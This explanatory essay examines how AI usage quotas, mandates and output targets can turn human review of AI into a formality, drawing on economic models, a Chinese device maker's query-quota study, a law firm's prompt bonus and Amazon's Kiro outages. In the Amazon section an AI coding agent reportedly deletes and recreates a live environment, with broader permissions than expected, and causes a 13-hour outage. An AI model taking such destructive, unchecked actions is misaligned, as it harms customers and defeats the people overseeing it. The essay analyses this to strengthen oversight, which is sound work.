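# Usage Quotas, Adoption Mandates and Whether Human Review of AI Really Happens

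## What human review is for and how targets compete with it

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person examines an AI system's output, or the case it concerns, before the result takes effect, with the power to change or stop it. For example, before making a diagnosis, a radiologist looks at a head scan on which software has marked a possible bleed, and a programmer reads AI-written code before releasing it. Organisations offer this review as a safeguard because AI systems make mistakes that testing did not find, and lawmakers have written it into rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

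Many of the same organisations also set targets for how often staff use AI, how many cases they finish in a day, or how closely they follow a model's recommendations. Each target can be sensible on its own. But reviewers have to meet the target and do the check in the same working day, and they usually answer to the same manager for both. Whether they still do the check depends on what they need for it and which of those things the target takes away.

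*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed to the extent that harm becomes less frequent or less severe. Oversight in this sense includes taking control when a system breaks down and retraining a model that has drifted. Review is the narrower job of catching wrong outputs one at a time. By this standard, a reviewer's signature has value only if the reviewer would have stopped a bad output.

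### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, information, skill, authority and a reason to disagree. For a radiologist, time means enough minutes to read the scan as well as the software's mark on it. Information means the scan itself and the patient's history, because a probability score alone gives the radiologist nothing to check it against. Skill is the ability to recognise a bleed that the software missed. Authority is the power to write a different diagnosis and have it stand. The reason to disagree is the easiest of the five to overlook. The radiologist must gain something by catching the error, even if only self-respect, and must not lose more by speaking up.

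This list is close to one by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is authority that really works, so a disconnected stop button doesn't count. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it, which in practice takes information, skill and time. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Self-control, which has no exact counterpart among the five needs, includes the ability to keep paying attention. A dull enough job can destroy that ability even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

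Nominal review exists on paper or as a click but would rarely catch an error. Genuine review is done by someone with the time, information, skill, authority and reason to find errors and act on them. If a hundred outputs are all correct, a reviewer who reads them carefully and one who approves them unread leave identical records, but only the first would have been likely to catch an error. Review can also fall between the two, and how much scrutiny is enough depends on the stakes.

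Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call nominal review "fictional human oversight", meaning that the arrangement looks supervised but the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. They say such reviewers may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives, a list that matches the five needs almost word for word. They also warn against reading too much into approval rates, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be rubber-stamping or may be working with a very good model. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a software workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or has no authority to stop it.

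Relins and Birks (2026) take a more pessimistic view in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, where the time for review can't be found even in principle. Their example is a police analyst checking an AI-written summary of evidence. To spot an error, the analyst must already know the right analysis or work it out afresh. Analysts who can do that hardly need the summary, and the rest can't check it. So the savings that justified adopting the AI exist only to the extent that people stop checking.

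This seems right about summaries, where the typical error is an omission that a reviewer can find only by reading the originals, but it is too strong as a general claim. Running tests on a piece of code, or opening a document to see whether it contains the sentence an AI quoted from it, takes far less time than producing the work did. Still, in nearly every kind of review, checking the work takes longer than clicking to approve it, so an employer who allows only enough time for the click has not allowed enough for the review.

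### Four kinds of pressure

Targets differ a good deal in which of these needs they damage.

| Pressure | What the employer counts or demands | What the reviewer loses first | What may follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage quota | A minimum amount of AI use, such as queries per month | Time | Skill, through less unaided practice |
| Adoption mandate | AI use, with no number attached | A reason to disagree | Skill |
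| Throughput target | Items finished per hour, day or month | Time | Information that nobody has time to open |
| Conformity target | How far the reviewer's decisions depart from the model's | Authority | A reason to disagree |

A **usage quota** is a minimum amount of AI use that an employer requires of a worker or team. A quota of queries does not by itself punish disagreement, because a worker can meet it while rejecting every answer. It affects review indirectly, by taking up time and producing more AI output for somebody to check. Counting accepted output, such as the share of code that came from AI, is worse for review because every rejection lowers the score.

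Usage is also a poor stand-in for results. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated supervisors working with an AI agent on software repairs. They told some supervisors to keep the agent working and others to get a correct result cheaply, and measured usage in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill. The first group used 21,100 tokens per task and solved 48.8% of the tasks, while the second used 9,400 and solved 48.2%. On hard tasks the extra work did help, with 39.8% solved against 25.0%. The supervisors were language models following instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a quota. It does illustrate that usage can more than double with little change in verified success overall.

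An **adoption mandate** is an instruction from management that staff must use AI, with or without a number. Unlike a quota of queries, a mandate without a number can never be completed, so workers may wonder how each output they reject looks to management. This could plausibly discourage them from speaking up about bad output, though direct evidence for this is thin. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, observe that institutions increasingly expect workers to use AI while leaving them responsible for the result. Mandates may also erode skill, though more slowly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies of automation and conclude that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided.

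A **throughput target** is a required number of items per hour, day or month, and it affects review mostly by limiting the time available for each item. A reviewer who works seven hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check an item properly can check 21 items a day. If the target is 60, the reviewer has an average of 7 minutes per item, about a third of the time needed. Checking all 60 properly would take 20 hours.

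The reviewer could instead give 18 items the full 20 minutes and approve the other 42 after a minute each. The log shows 60 reviewed items either way. Which approach is better depends on how hard the errors are to find. If most are visible at a glance, spending 7 minutes on each item may catch a fair number. If they only show up after fifteen minutes of checking, that approach catches almost none, and the 18 full checks are more useful, especially if the reviewer can pick out the risky items. With a target of 20, the reviewer could have checked every item fully. These numbers are made up, but any real case involves the same three quantities: the target, the time available and the time a proper check takes. An employer who knows the target but not how long a proper check takes can't tell whether the review is possible.

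A **conformity target** limits how far a reviewer's decisions may depart from a model's output. Such a target can make review nominal even when reviewers have plenty of time and information. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the employer tolerates 2 departures. A reviewer who corrects all 5 errors breaks the target by doing the job well. The reviewer still has formal authority to overrule the model, but each correction after the second counts against the reviewer. Less formal rules can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report each time they override a system, and who doubt that they can explain themselves well, may let the output stand.

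### Why a small reward can empty out the check

People neglect what their employer hopes for and attend to what it rewards. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this old observation its best-known name in 1975, in a paper he later updated as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995). One of his examples closely resembles AI review. An American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, and it also set a standard for the percentage of claims paid within two days. Patients complained when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. Writing back to a doctor to clarify an ambiguous statement would have hurt the two-day figure. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

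Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed that this is folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other may be a sensible way to do it. An insurer, for example, wants claims paid both quickly and correctly. Their argument works if something other than the reward supports the unrewarded goal, but Kerr's insurer had nothing that did.

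Kerr offered examples, and the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave a formal account of why the pull is so strong. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* studies a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Its examples are teachers, who can be measured by their pupils' test scores but not by their pupils' curiosity, and building contractors, whose punctuality is easier to observe than their attention to detail. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who has items to clear and errors to look for.

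Let $m$ be the attention a worker gives to the measured task and $c$ the attention they give to checking, which the employer cannot see.

1. The effort costs the worker $C(m + c)$. Only the total matters, so an hour of checking is exactly as tiring as an hour of clearing items.
2. Work is not unpleasant from the first minute. Up to some total, say seven hours a day, the worker is content to work without any extra reward; beyond that, more work becomes a burden.
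3. Pay is a fixed wage plus a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance.
4. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero. The worker puts in the seven hours and does not care how they divide. If the employer asks for four hours of checking, the worker has no reason to refuse.
5. Suppose $\alpha$ is a penny. Moving an hour from checking to the measured task leaves total effort unchanged, so the worker is no more tired and is slightly better paid. The same holds for the next hour and the one after that, until $c$ is zero.

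As soon as $\alpha$ is above zero, the person spends all their working time on the measured task. The size of the reward affects only how long they work in total. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worth nothing to the employer if the unmeasured part gets no attention, so the best contract of the simple kind they study pays only a fixed wage, even when a good measure of the other task exists. A fixed wage protects the check because the person gains nothing by skipping it.

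Such a stark result depends on strong assumptions, and real workplaces break most of them to some degree. The important one is that the two activities compete for the same effort. In the more general version of the model they can be complements, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier, and then rewarding the measured task can increase the unmeasured one. A usage quota could have this effect on beginners, since somebody who has used a system two hundred times has probably learned some of the ways it goes wrong. It is hard to see how a throughput target could, because it rewards reviewers for spending less time on each item.

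The assumption that unchecked work is worthless is too strong for most AI review. The conclusion that a fixed wage is best depends on it, but the collapse of checking in step 5 does not. If a system is right 95 times in 100, its unchecked output has considerable value, and an employer might reasonably accept less checking in return for more volume. But an employer who does this should stop telling customers that a person checks every case.

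The model also assumes a steady reward per unit, whereas a target is a threshold. The pressure can be severe below the threshold and may disappear past it, which is why a target of 20 in the example above does no harm and a target of 60 does a great deal. The paper is theoretical, and the evidence it cites is indirect. For example, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. None of the evidence concerns people checking machines.

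The most common objection in practice is that professionals care about their work. Kerr conceded that some employees will do the job well whatever the rewards, adding that an employer who benefits from this is "only a fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) adds that measurement and pay are only some of the ways companies shape behaviour. In the 1991 model, this kind of pride means that the worker no longer finds the two activities interchangeable. If checking gives the worker some private satisfaction, and each further hour adds a little less of it, even the smallest reward for the other activity no longer eliminates checking. The worker moves hours away from checking only until the satisfaction lost by moving another hour equals the pay gained, so the damage grows with the size of the reward.

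How much reviewers' pride in their work protects review is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by trade. Employers can also strengthen or weaken this protection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to want to do their jobs properly if they find them motivating and satisfying. But even a reviewer who takes great pride in the work cannot do 60 twenty-minute checks in seven hours.

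Liability is a second way to give checking a value of its own. Xu and colleagues prove that a worker will choose the socially right amount of verification if the expected fine for approving a defect equals the damage the defect does. If a defect does $2,000 of damage and audits uncover one defect in twenty, the fine must be $40,000, and Xu and colleagues assume that the employer can collect it. Few employees could pay that much or would take a job that carried the risk. Weaker forms of accountability, such as recording the reviewer's name on the approval, may still help. But fear of blame does not always encourage checking, because a reviewer can be as afraid of wrongly overriding the AI as of wrongly approving its work.

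Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that, without using fines, employers can put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong rewards for output in the first don't draw effort away from the second. For AI work, this would mean that people who produce with AI may have targets while the people who check them have none. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend using reviewers who do not benefit from approval and avoiding productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that separating tasks has a limit in the case of factory piece rates, where a worker can always trade care for speed. Counting completed reviews has the same problem, because completing a review and taking care over it are part of one task that can't be split between two people. The remaining option is to measure care as well, for example by planting known errors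 among the real items.

### Poor checking without a quota

People also check badly when they have no target to meet. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This is most likely with a system that works well, because people who check a reliable machine usually find nothing wrong. After a long run without bad consequences, reviewers can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect in people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. The agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to what each request is for.

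Checking can also decline without any bias. In the model that Huang and colleagues built, a perfectly rational worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the effort reveals the mistake, times what the worker gains by correcting it. If the AI's error rate falls from 35% to 5%, that benefit falls to a seventh of what it was, but checking takes as much effort as before. The worker also has less at stake than the employer. In the paper's illustrative settings, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so some checks that the institution would want are not worth the effort to the worker. A small difference in how well two workers detect errors can also mean, in the model, that one verifies the AI's work while the other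 hands everything over and verifies nothing. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes how, under some payment schemes, the employer's cost of keeping people checking grows rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

This makes it hard to tell from poor review alone whether a target caused it. If staff at a company with a quota approve nearly everything within seconds, the quota may be the cause, or the system may be so reliable that they stopped checking long before the quota was set. Separating these explanations requires comparing the same reviewers before and after a target changed, or similar reviewers working under different targets.

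## A medical-device company's quota of 200 AI queries a month

In 2025 a Chinese medical-device company accidentally created a comparison of this kind, though for AI use rather than review. It required its office staff to send an AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, then halved the quota in some branches but not others. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, analysed the text and time of every query. Researchers who study gamed targets usually have to infer the gaming from odd patterns in reported results, but this team could read what the workers typed.

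*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) studies a company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. The company employs about 9,000 people in 46 branches across China, and the paper places it among the world's leading makers of cardiovascular devices. On 1 March 2025 it opened an AI chat assistant to roughly 5,000 employees outside production. It had built the assistant on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tuned them on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a profile of the account and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 for a manual search. But only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant by the end of March.

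On 31 March the chief executive's office began requiring every non-production employee to make 200 AI queries a month, or about ten each working day. Employees who missed the quota received a formal warning the first time and a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly. According to Gong, Li and Pu, the warning applied only below 180 queries.

A large minority of employees ignored the rule, and about 41% had still never sent a query by the end of June, three months after it began. From March to December, employees sent no queries in nearly half of the employee-months (one employee in one month) analysed, although that count includes March, before the rule began. Gong and colleagues' figures on gaming therefore describe the people who used the assistant, not the whole workforce. The researchers do not report how many people the company fined.

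### How staff met the quota

Among employee-months with any use under the 200-query rule, 12% ended on exactly 200 queries. People who use a tool only when it helps them have no reason to stop at a round number. Only 5% of the employee-months exceeded 220 queries, so there was no sizeable group of enthusiasts who went well past the target. The other 95% includes people who stopped after five queries, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone landed close to the target.

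The timing of the queries also supports this. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few working days accounted for 7% to 8%. If staff had spread their use evenly, each day would have accounted for about 5%.

The content of the queries is the most direct evidence. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as low quality, meaning repeated or off-task. They marked a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, sorted each query by relevance as clearly work-related, generic or weakly work-related, or personal or off-task. In the examples in its instructions, a question about planning a trial batch for a new production line was clearly work-related, one about misaligned spreadsheet columns was generic, and a request for a groom's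 wedding speech was off-task. The model received the employee's position, branch and department along with the query, but not the date, the quota in force or the employee's sales, so it could not favour one period over another.

To check these labels, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's labels matched the human majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally treat anything above 0.8 as very high. The three people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.872 on a related measure. Gong and colleagues also scored each query by how close its meaning was to descriptions of the firm and of the employee's job, which doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, and got similar results.

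The 31% figure could overstate or understate gaming. It may include people who repeated a question hoping for a better answer, or who asked about dinner because they wanted to know. But a repeated question with one word changed was not counted as a repeat, and the classifier's rules treat a single term from the employee's own field as clearly work-related. A salesperson who typed the name of a heart valve just to get from 199 queries to 200 would therefore have been counted as using the AI for work. Undercounting seems the bigger danger, since anyone short of queries on the last day of the month could type in names from the product catalogue.

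### Halving the quota

After three months, branches told headquarters that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to produce. Headquarters cut the quota to 100 in July 2025 without looking at usage figures or the queries. It announced the change in a memo, although the original rule had come as a formal notice. Some branches took the memo as binding and told their staff, while others waited for confirmation. Excluding four very small branches, 19 switched to the lower quota in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept enforcing the 200-query rule through the end of the year.

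This muddle is what lets the researchers estimate an effect. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. Take a branch that switched in July and compare its queries before and after. The change reflects the lower quota, but also anything else that happened that summer.
2. Take a branch that still enforced 200 queries and compare the same months. Its change reflects everything except the lower quota.
3. Subtract the second change from the first. If use fell from 100 queries to 65 in the switching branch and from 100 to 95 in the other (invented numbers), the estimated effect is a fall of 30, and the other 5 would have happened anyway.

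Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. A regression applies it to all branches and months at once:

$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,\mathit{LowerTarget}_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is an outcome, such as the number of queries, for employee $i$ in branch $j$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs each employee's usual level, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs anything that affected all employees in a given month, such as a long holiday. $\mathit{LowerTarget}_{jt}$ equals 1 when the branch has the 100-query quota and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the average effect of switching to the lower quota. $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the remaining unexplained variation.

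The main assumption is that, without the switch, use and sales in the switching branches would have followed the same trends as in the other branches. The trends were similar before the switch, and neither branch size nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch. However, branches that eventually switched had averaged 88 queries per employee a month beforehand, against 67 in those that never did. With 42 branches, a gap that size could easily be chance, but a test could also miss a real difference. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a branch with energetic managers might have acted on the memo at once and changed other things in the same month, because similar earlier trends can't rule that out.

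Lowering the monthly quota to 100 queries reduced monthly use by about 29 queries per employee, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop, and their share of all queries fell from 31% to 18%. The end-of-month rush was also milder. People still aimed for the target, with 11% of active employee-months ending on exactly 100, but a quarter went more than 10% past it, up from 5%.

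Employees who had come within 20 queries of the old target in at least one month differed from everyone else, which the averages don't show.

| Change in monthly queries per employee | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Non-repeated and work-related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Employees who had been near 200 | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Other employees | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |

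Employees near the old target cut about 20 work-related queries a month along with the filler. It's unclear how much of this was a loss, because some of those queries may have been filler that mentioned a product name. The contrast between the groups may be somewhat exaggerated, because people selected for a month of high use tend to use less afterward anyway, and the regression doesn't separate this decline from the effect of the switch. Employees who had chosen to try the assistant before it was required also cut their repeated and off-task queries, so the quota had led even people interested in the tool to submit filler.

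Gong and colleagues checked these results in many ways. Regressions of this type can give wrong estimates when they compare branches that switch later with branches that have already switched. An estimator that avoids this problem gave a fall of 31 queries. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, which produced effects centred on zero, with the real estimates far out in the tails. The finding that work-related use held steady is the least robust. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that use runs from 14 fewer queries a month to 7 more. When the researchers let each branch follow its own time trend, the fall in work-related queries grew to about 9, and filler made up 73% of the total decline instead of 90%.

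### The rise in sales

The researchers could observe individual results only for sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. After the switch, their monthly sales rose by 7%. The estimate stays close to 7% when any one branch is left out, and a statistical method designed for small numbers of groups gives a range from about 1% to 14%.

The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant for better purposes, or had fewer interruptions at the end of the month, and they acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. But if a throwaway query takes two minutes, 30 of them take an hour a month, which is well under 1% of working time. The paper's correlations give a similarly small figure. Each repeated or off-task query is associated with 0.025% lower sales, and the average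 salesperson made about 28 fewer, which would account for a 0.7% rise in sales, a tenth of the estimated 7%. The rest could come from the calmer month-end, something else that changed in those branches, or chance. A true effect near the bottom of the range would fit these calculations much better than 7% does.

In January, Gong, Li and Pu reported that salespeople who sent more queries in total sold less. In the September analysis, which compares each person's months with one another, that relationship is too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated and off-task queries are still associated with lower sales, and work-related queries with higher sales.

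### What the mandate achieved

The quota did get people to try the assistant. In April, the first month of the rule, 31.2% of all employees used it for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. The share who had ever used it rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 59.1% at the end of June.

The rule began everywhere on the same day, so there is no branch without it to compare against. The assistant was only a month old, and some people would have started using it eventually without the rule. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied firms that gave randomly chosen workers Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Only 10% of those workers never used it, and weekly use settled at around 37%. Still, a jump of 31 percentage points in the month the rule began is hard to explain without the rule.

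A 2019 experiment at a Chinese online education company provides better causal evidence that compulsion starts adoption. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, followed 171 salespeople who booked trial lessons for prospective pupils. They could choose the teacher themselves or let an algorithm choose, and they used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, often the least promising. For three weeks the company forced one group to use the algorithm, barred another from using it, and left a third free to choose. In the month after the experiment, the forced group's use was 15.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase was greatest among people whose sales had improved most during the three weeks, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm and not merely formed a habit.

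That mandate differed from MedTech's. It ended after three weeks, and nobody could inflate their usage, because each use was a real booking. The salespeople also found out whether the pupil bought lessons, so they could judge the algorithm by its results. They had little else to judge it by, because the forced group's screen did not list the available teachers, as Cao and colleagues explain in their appendices, and so there was nothing to compare with the algorithm's choice. The salespeople's trust was probably warranted, since forced use made no significant difference to the share of leads who bought. But they were learning to rely on a system, which is a different skill from catching its mistakes. Cao also warns, in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, that employees who feel pressure without a clear context may resist more.

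Milder methods may work too. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard in which employers substantially raised adoption by providing AI tools and promoting them. MedTech threatened fines within a month of opening the assistant, so nobody knows what encouragement would have done there. A quota of 100 might have worked as well as 200 from the start. First use briefly rose when branches lowered the quota, which at least suggests that the lower quota didn't deter newcomers.

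### What this implies for review

Gong and colleagues observed what employees typed and, for some, what they sold. They did not observe what employees did with the answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the study does not measure whether or how well employees reviewed them.

Failing to check an answer hardly matters when the query is filler. Somebody who asks for a wedding speech on the last working day of May just to reach 200 will probably never use it. But engineers used the assistant's answers about competitors' technical parameters, and salespeople used its pitches to hospitals. A wrong figure in either could do real damage, and checking the source document would often catch it.

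The quota could have discouraged employees from checking source documents by taking up their time. An employee with 60 queries to send before a deadline is unlikely to open many sources. Staff did complain about the time, and they did rush to send queries at the end of the month. But the data fit equally well with the same employee sending 50 throwaway queries and carefully checking the ten useful answers. The quota also did not penalise anyone for rejecting a bad answer.

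Lowering the quota may have helped in a second way. Queries with the highest relevance score, which name a concrete product together with a particular customer, dataset or constraint, rose by 11.5 per employee a month. People with a real task have more reason to check whether the answer is right, though they may still not do it. In a separate experiment on AI assistance, Chen, Gong and colleagues found that professionals gave up some final quality to save time.

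The query logs could provide a crude test of whether users read the answers, though not of whether they check them. If a user sends the next query four seconds after receiving a page of text, that is good evidence that they didn't read the page. A long gap would be little evidence that they did, since they may have been doing something else. Gong and colleagues don't report these gaps.

A firmer conclusion is that an employer can't use a count like MedTech's as evidence that staff engage with AI output, let alone that they check it. MedTech's interface showed each employee a running total, and the company enforced its quota using the same number. About a third of that total came from repeats and off-task questions, and the count didn't distinguish a wedding speech from a customer enquiry.

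### A law firm's bonus for a million prompts

Shoosmiths (2025), a British law firm with about 1,000 lawyers, offered a reward instead of imposing a fine. In April 2025 it promised to add £1m to its staff bonus pool if staff together sent Microsoft Copilot one million prompts within the financial year. It calculated that four prompts per person each working day would comfortably exceed the target, and it shared usage figures across the firm every month. Staff reached the target more than four months early, according to City AM's *Shoosmiths to give staff extra £1m after hitting AI target*.

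Artificial Lawyer's *Shoosmiths’ Pavlovian AI Experiment Succeeds, What Now?* (2025) asked whether the bonus had led people to waste time on low-value prompts. The question is fair, but each person had little incentive to do so. The bonus came to roughly £770 for each of about 1,300 eligible staff, and a single prompt earned its writer less than a tenth of a penny on average. MedTech, by contrast, fined individuals who missed their quota. That difference should have meant less filler at Shoosmiths, though the monthly figures may have added some social pressure. Shoosmiths' target was also lower, at about 64 prompts per eligible employee a month. The amount of filler there is unknown without an analysis of the prompts like the one at MedTech.

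The published material doesn't include a measure of checking either. The stakes may have been modest, since the firm told the Law Gazette that it did not use Copilot for tasks that needed legal expertise. Staff used it to polish emails, summarise and do research, although a bad summary can still mislead a lawyer. In 2026 the firm set aside a second £1m, this time to encourage staff to earn certificates in AI skills. The lowest of the four levels covers risks such as invented facts, so this bonus at least rewards knowledge that a reviewer needs.

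The closest thing to evidence about review is a remark by the chief executive, David Jackson, in City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm’s bonus pot*. Partners had used Copilot much less than junior lawyers, and Jackson took this as a sign that they still supervised work with an old-fashioned "human sense check". But a partner could send few prompts whether they read every draft or none. Partners also had less reason to send prompts because the firm had excluded them from the bonus, as Simpson reported in *Shoosmiths offers £1 million bonus pot to encourage AI use among staff*.

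## Amazon's AI usage target and its outages of 2025 and 2026

Shoosmiths used Copilot mostly for emails, summaries and research, but Amazon's engineers use AI on the software behind its shop and cloud business, where one bad change can stop customers from paying. Amazon tracks how much its engineers use AI, and in 2026 reporters linked several of the company's outages to AI tools. Pressure to use AI may well have led engineers to check its output less, but the public evidence doesn't establish this, and Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

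Most of the reporting comes from the Financial Times, CNBC and Business Insider, whose reporters saw internal documents or spoke to unnamed staff. Amazon replied through spokespeople and in posts on its website.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Amazon introduces Kiro, its AI coding tool |
| Mid-December 2025 | Cost Explorer, a cloud billing service, fails in one region after engineers let Kiro make changes |
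| 20 February 2026 | The Financial Times reports the failure, and Amazon disputes its account |
| 5 March 2026 | Shoppers lose access to checkout, accounts and prices for about six hours |
| 10 March 2026 | Amazon's retail technology staff meet to discuss recent outages |
| 12 May 2026 | The Financial Times reports that staff are running trivial AI tasks to climb a leaderboard, KiroRank |
| 29 May 2026 | Amazon closes KiroRank |
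| 27 October 2026 | Amazon publishes a memo that calls its own usage metrics "deeply flawed" |

### What Amazon asked of its engineers

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Its in-house tool is Kiro, which Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* dates to July 2025. Kiro is an agent, so it can run commands as well as write code, and it can change live systems if its user has permission.

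The weekly target is easy to meet, since a developer only has to ask AI one question that week. MedTech's quota required about ten queries every working day. Amazon's target could still affect people through their managers, who may want their own team's figure to look good, but meeting it needn't take much time away from review.

Amazon's retail division, which it calls Stores, set more demanding goals. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained. The division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, which build AI into every stage of their work, and about 60% had done so by February 2026. It expected some teams to triple their code output and at least 25 teams to increase theirs tenfold within the year. It also tracked how many changes each engineer released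 into live systems per week.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed part of this in Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026), referring to "ambitious goals" for some Stores engineering teams in 2026 but giving no figures. The same article lists the division's principles for using AI, one of which requires everything the teams deploy to be auditable, understandable and traceable, even if performance suffers. This makes review possible but doesn't give anyone the time to do it. A team that triples its output has roughly three times as much to check, so the output goals affect review more than the weekly usage target does.

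### The Cost Explorer interruption in December 2025

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud unit, let Kiro make some changes, and a system that customers used went down for 13 hours. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings it was working on. The Standard reported this in *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing the Financial Times.

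Amazon describes a much smaller event, saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's explanation that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a command typed by hand.

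Both sides agree that AI tools played some part, but they disagree about the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that engineer would have had to decide to delete it. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a problem may not expect it to delete the environment. The excess permissions made the accident possible, and the agent may have made it more likely. The disagreement matters less for human review, since on either account a destructive change reached a live service and nobody stopped it.

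The two sides also disagree about whether a second event occurred. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* says a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages, and that the engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a summary of the Tom's Hardware article, adds that the other incident had no effect on customers. If that is correct, the employee may have counted an internal failure that Amazon doesn't regard as an outage.

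Two human checks could have stopped the deletion, and one was the user's approval. Amazon told reporters that, by default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before taking any action. Amazon's statements don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. Either way, the senior employee's account suggests that nobody looked closely.

The evidence is better for the other check, approval by a second person. Amazon says the safeguards it added afterwards include "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means the live systems that customers use). Amazon would not have needed to add this rule if it had already applied to the engineer's role.

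A colleague could plausibly have caught the mistake. Deleting a whole environment to repair one fault looks wrong at a glance, so even a hurried reviewer might have asked about it. The colleague also would not have been the one trying to finish the repair.

The protection the new rule gives depends on what the colleague reviews. Amazon's wording refers to access. If a colleague approves an engineer's request to enter a live system and the agent deletes something 40 minutes later, the colleague has reviewed the request but not the deletion. The rule is much stronger if the colleague sees each destructive command before it runs, though the extra requests bring back the inattention that Mitchell et al. describe.

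### The retail outages of March 2026

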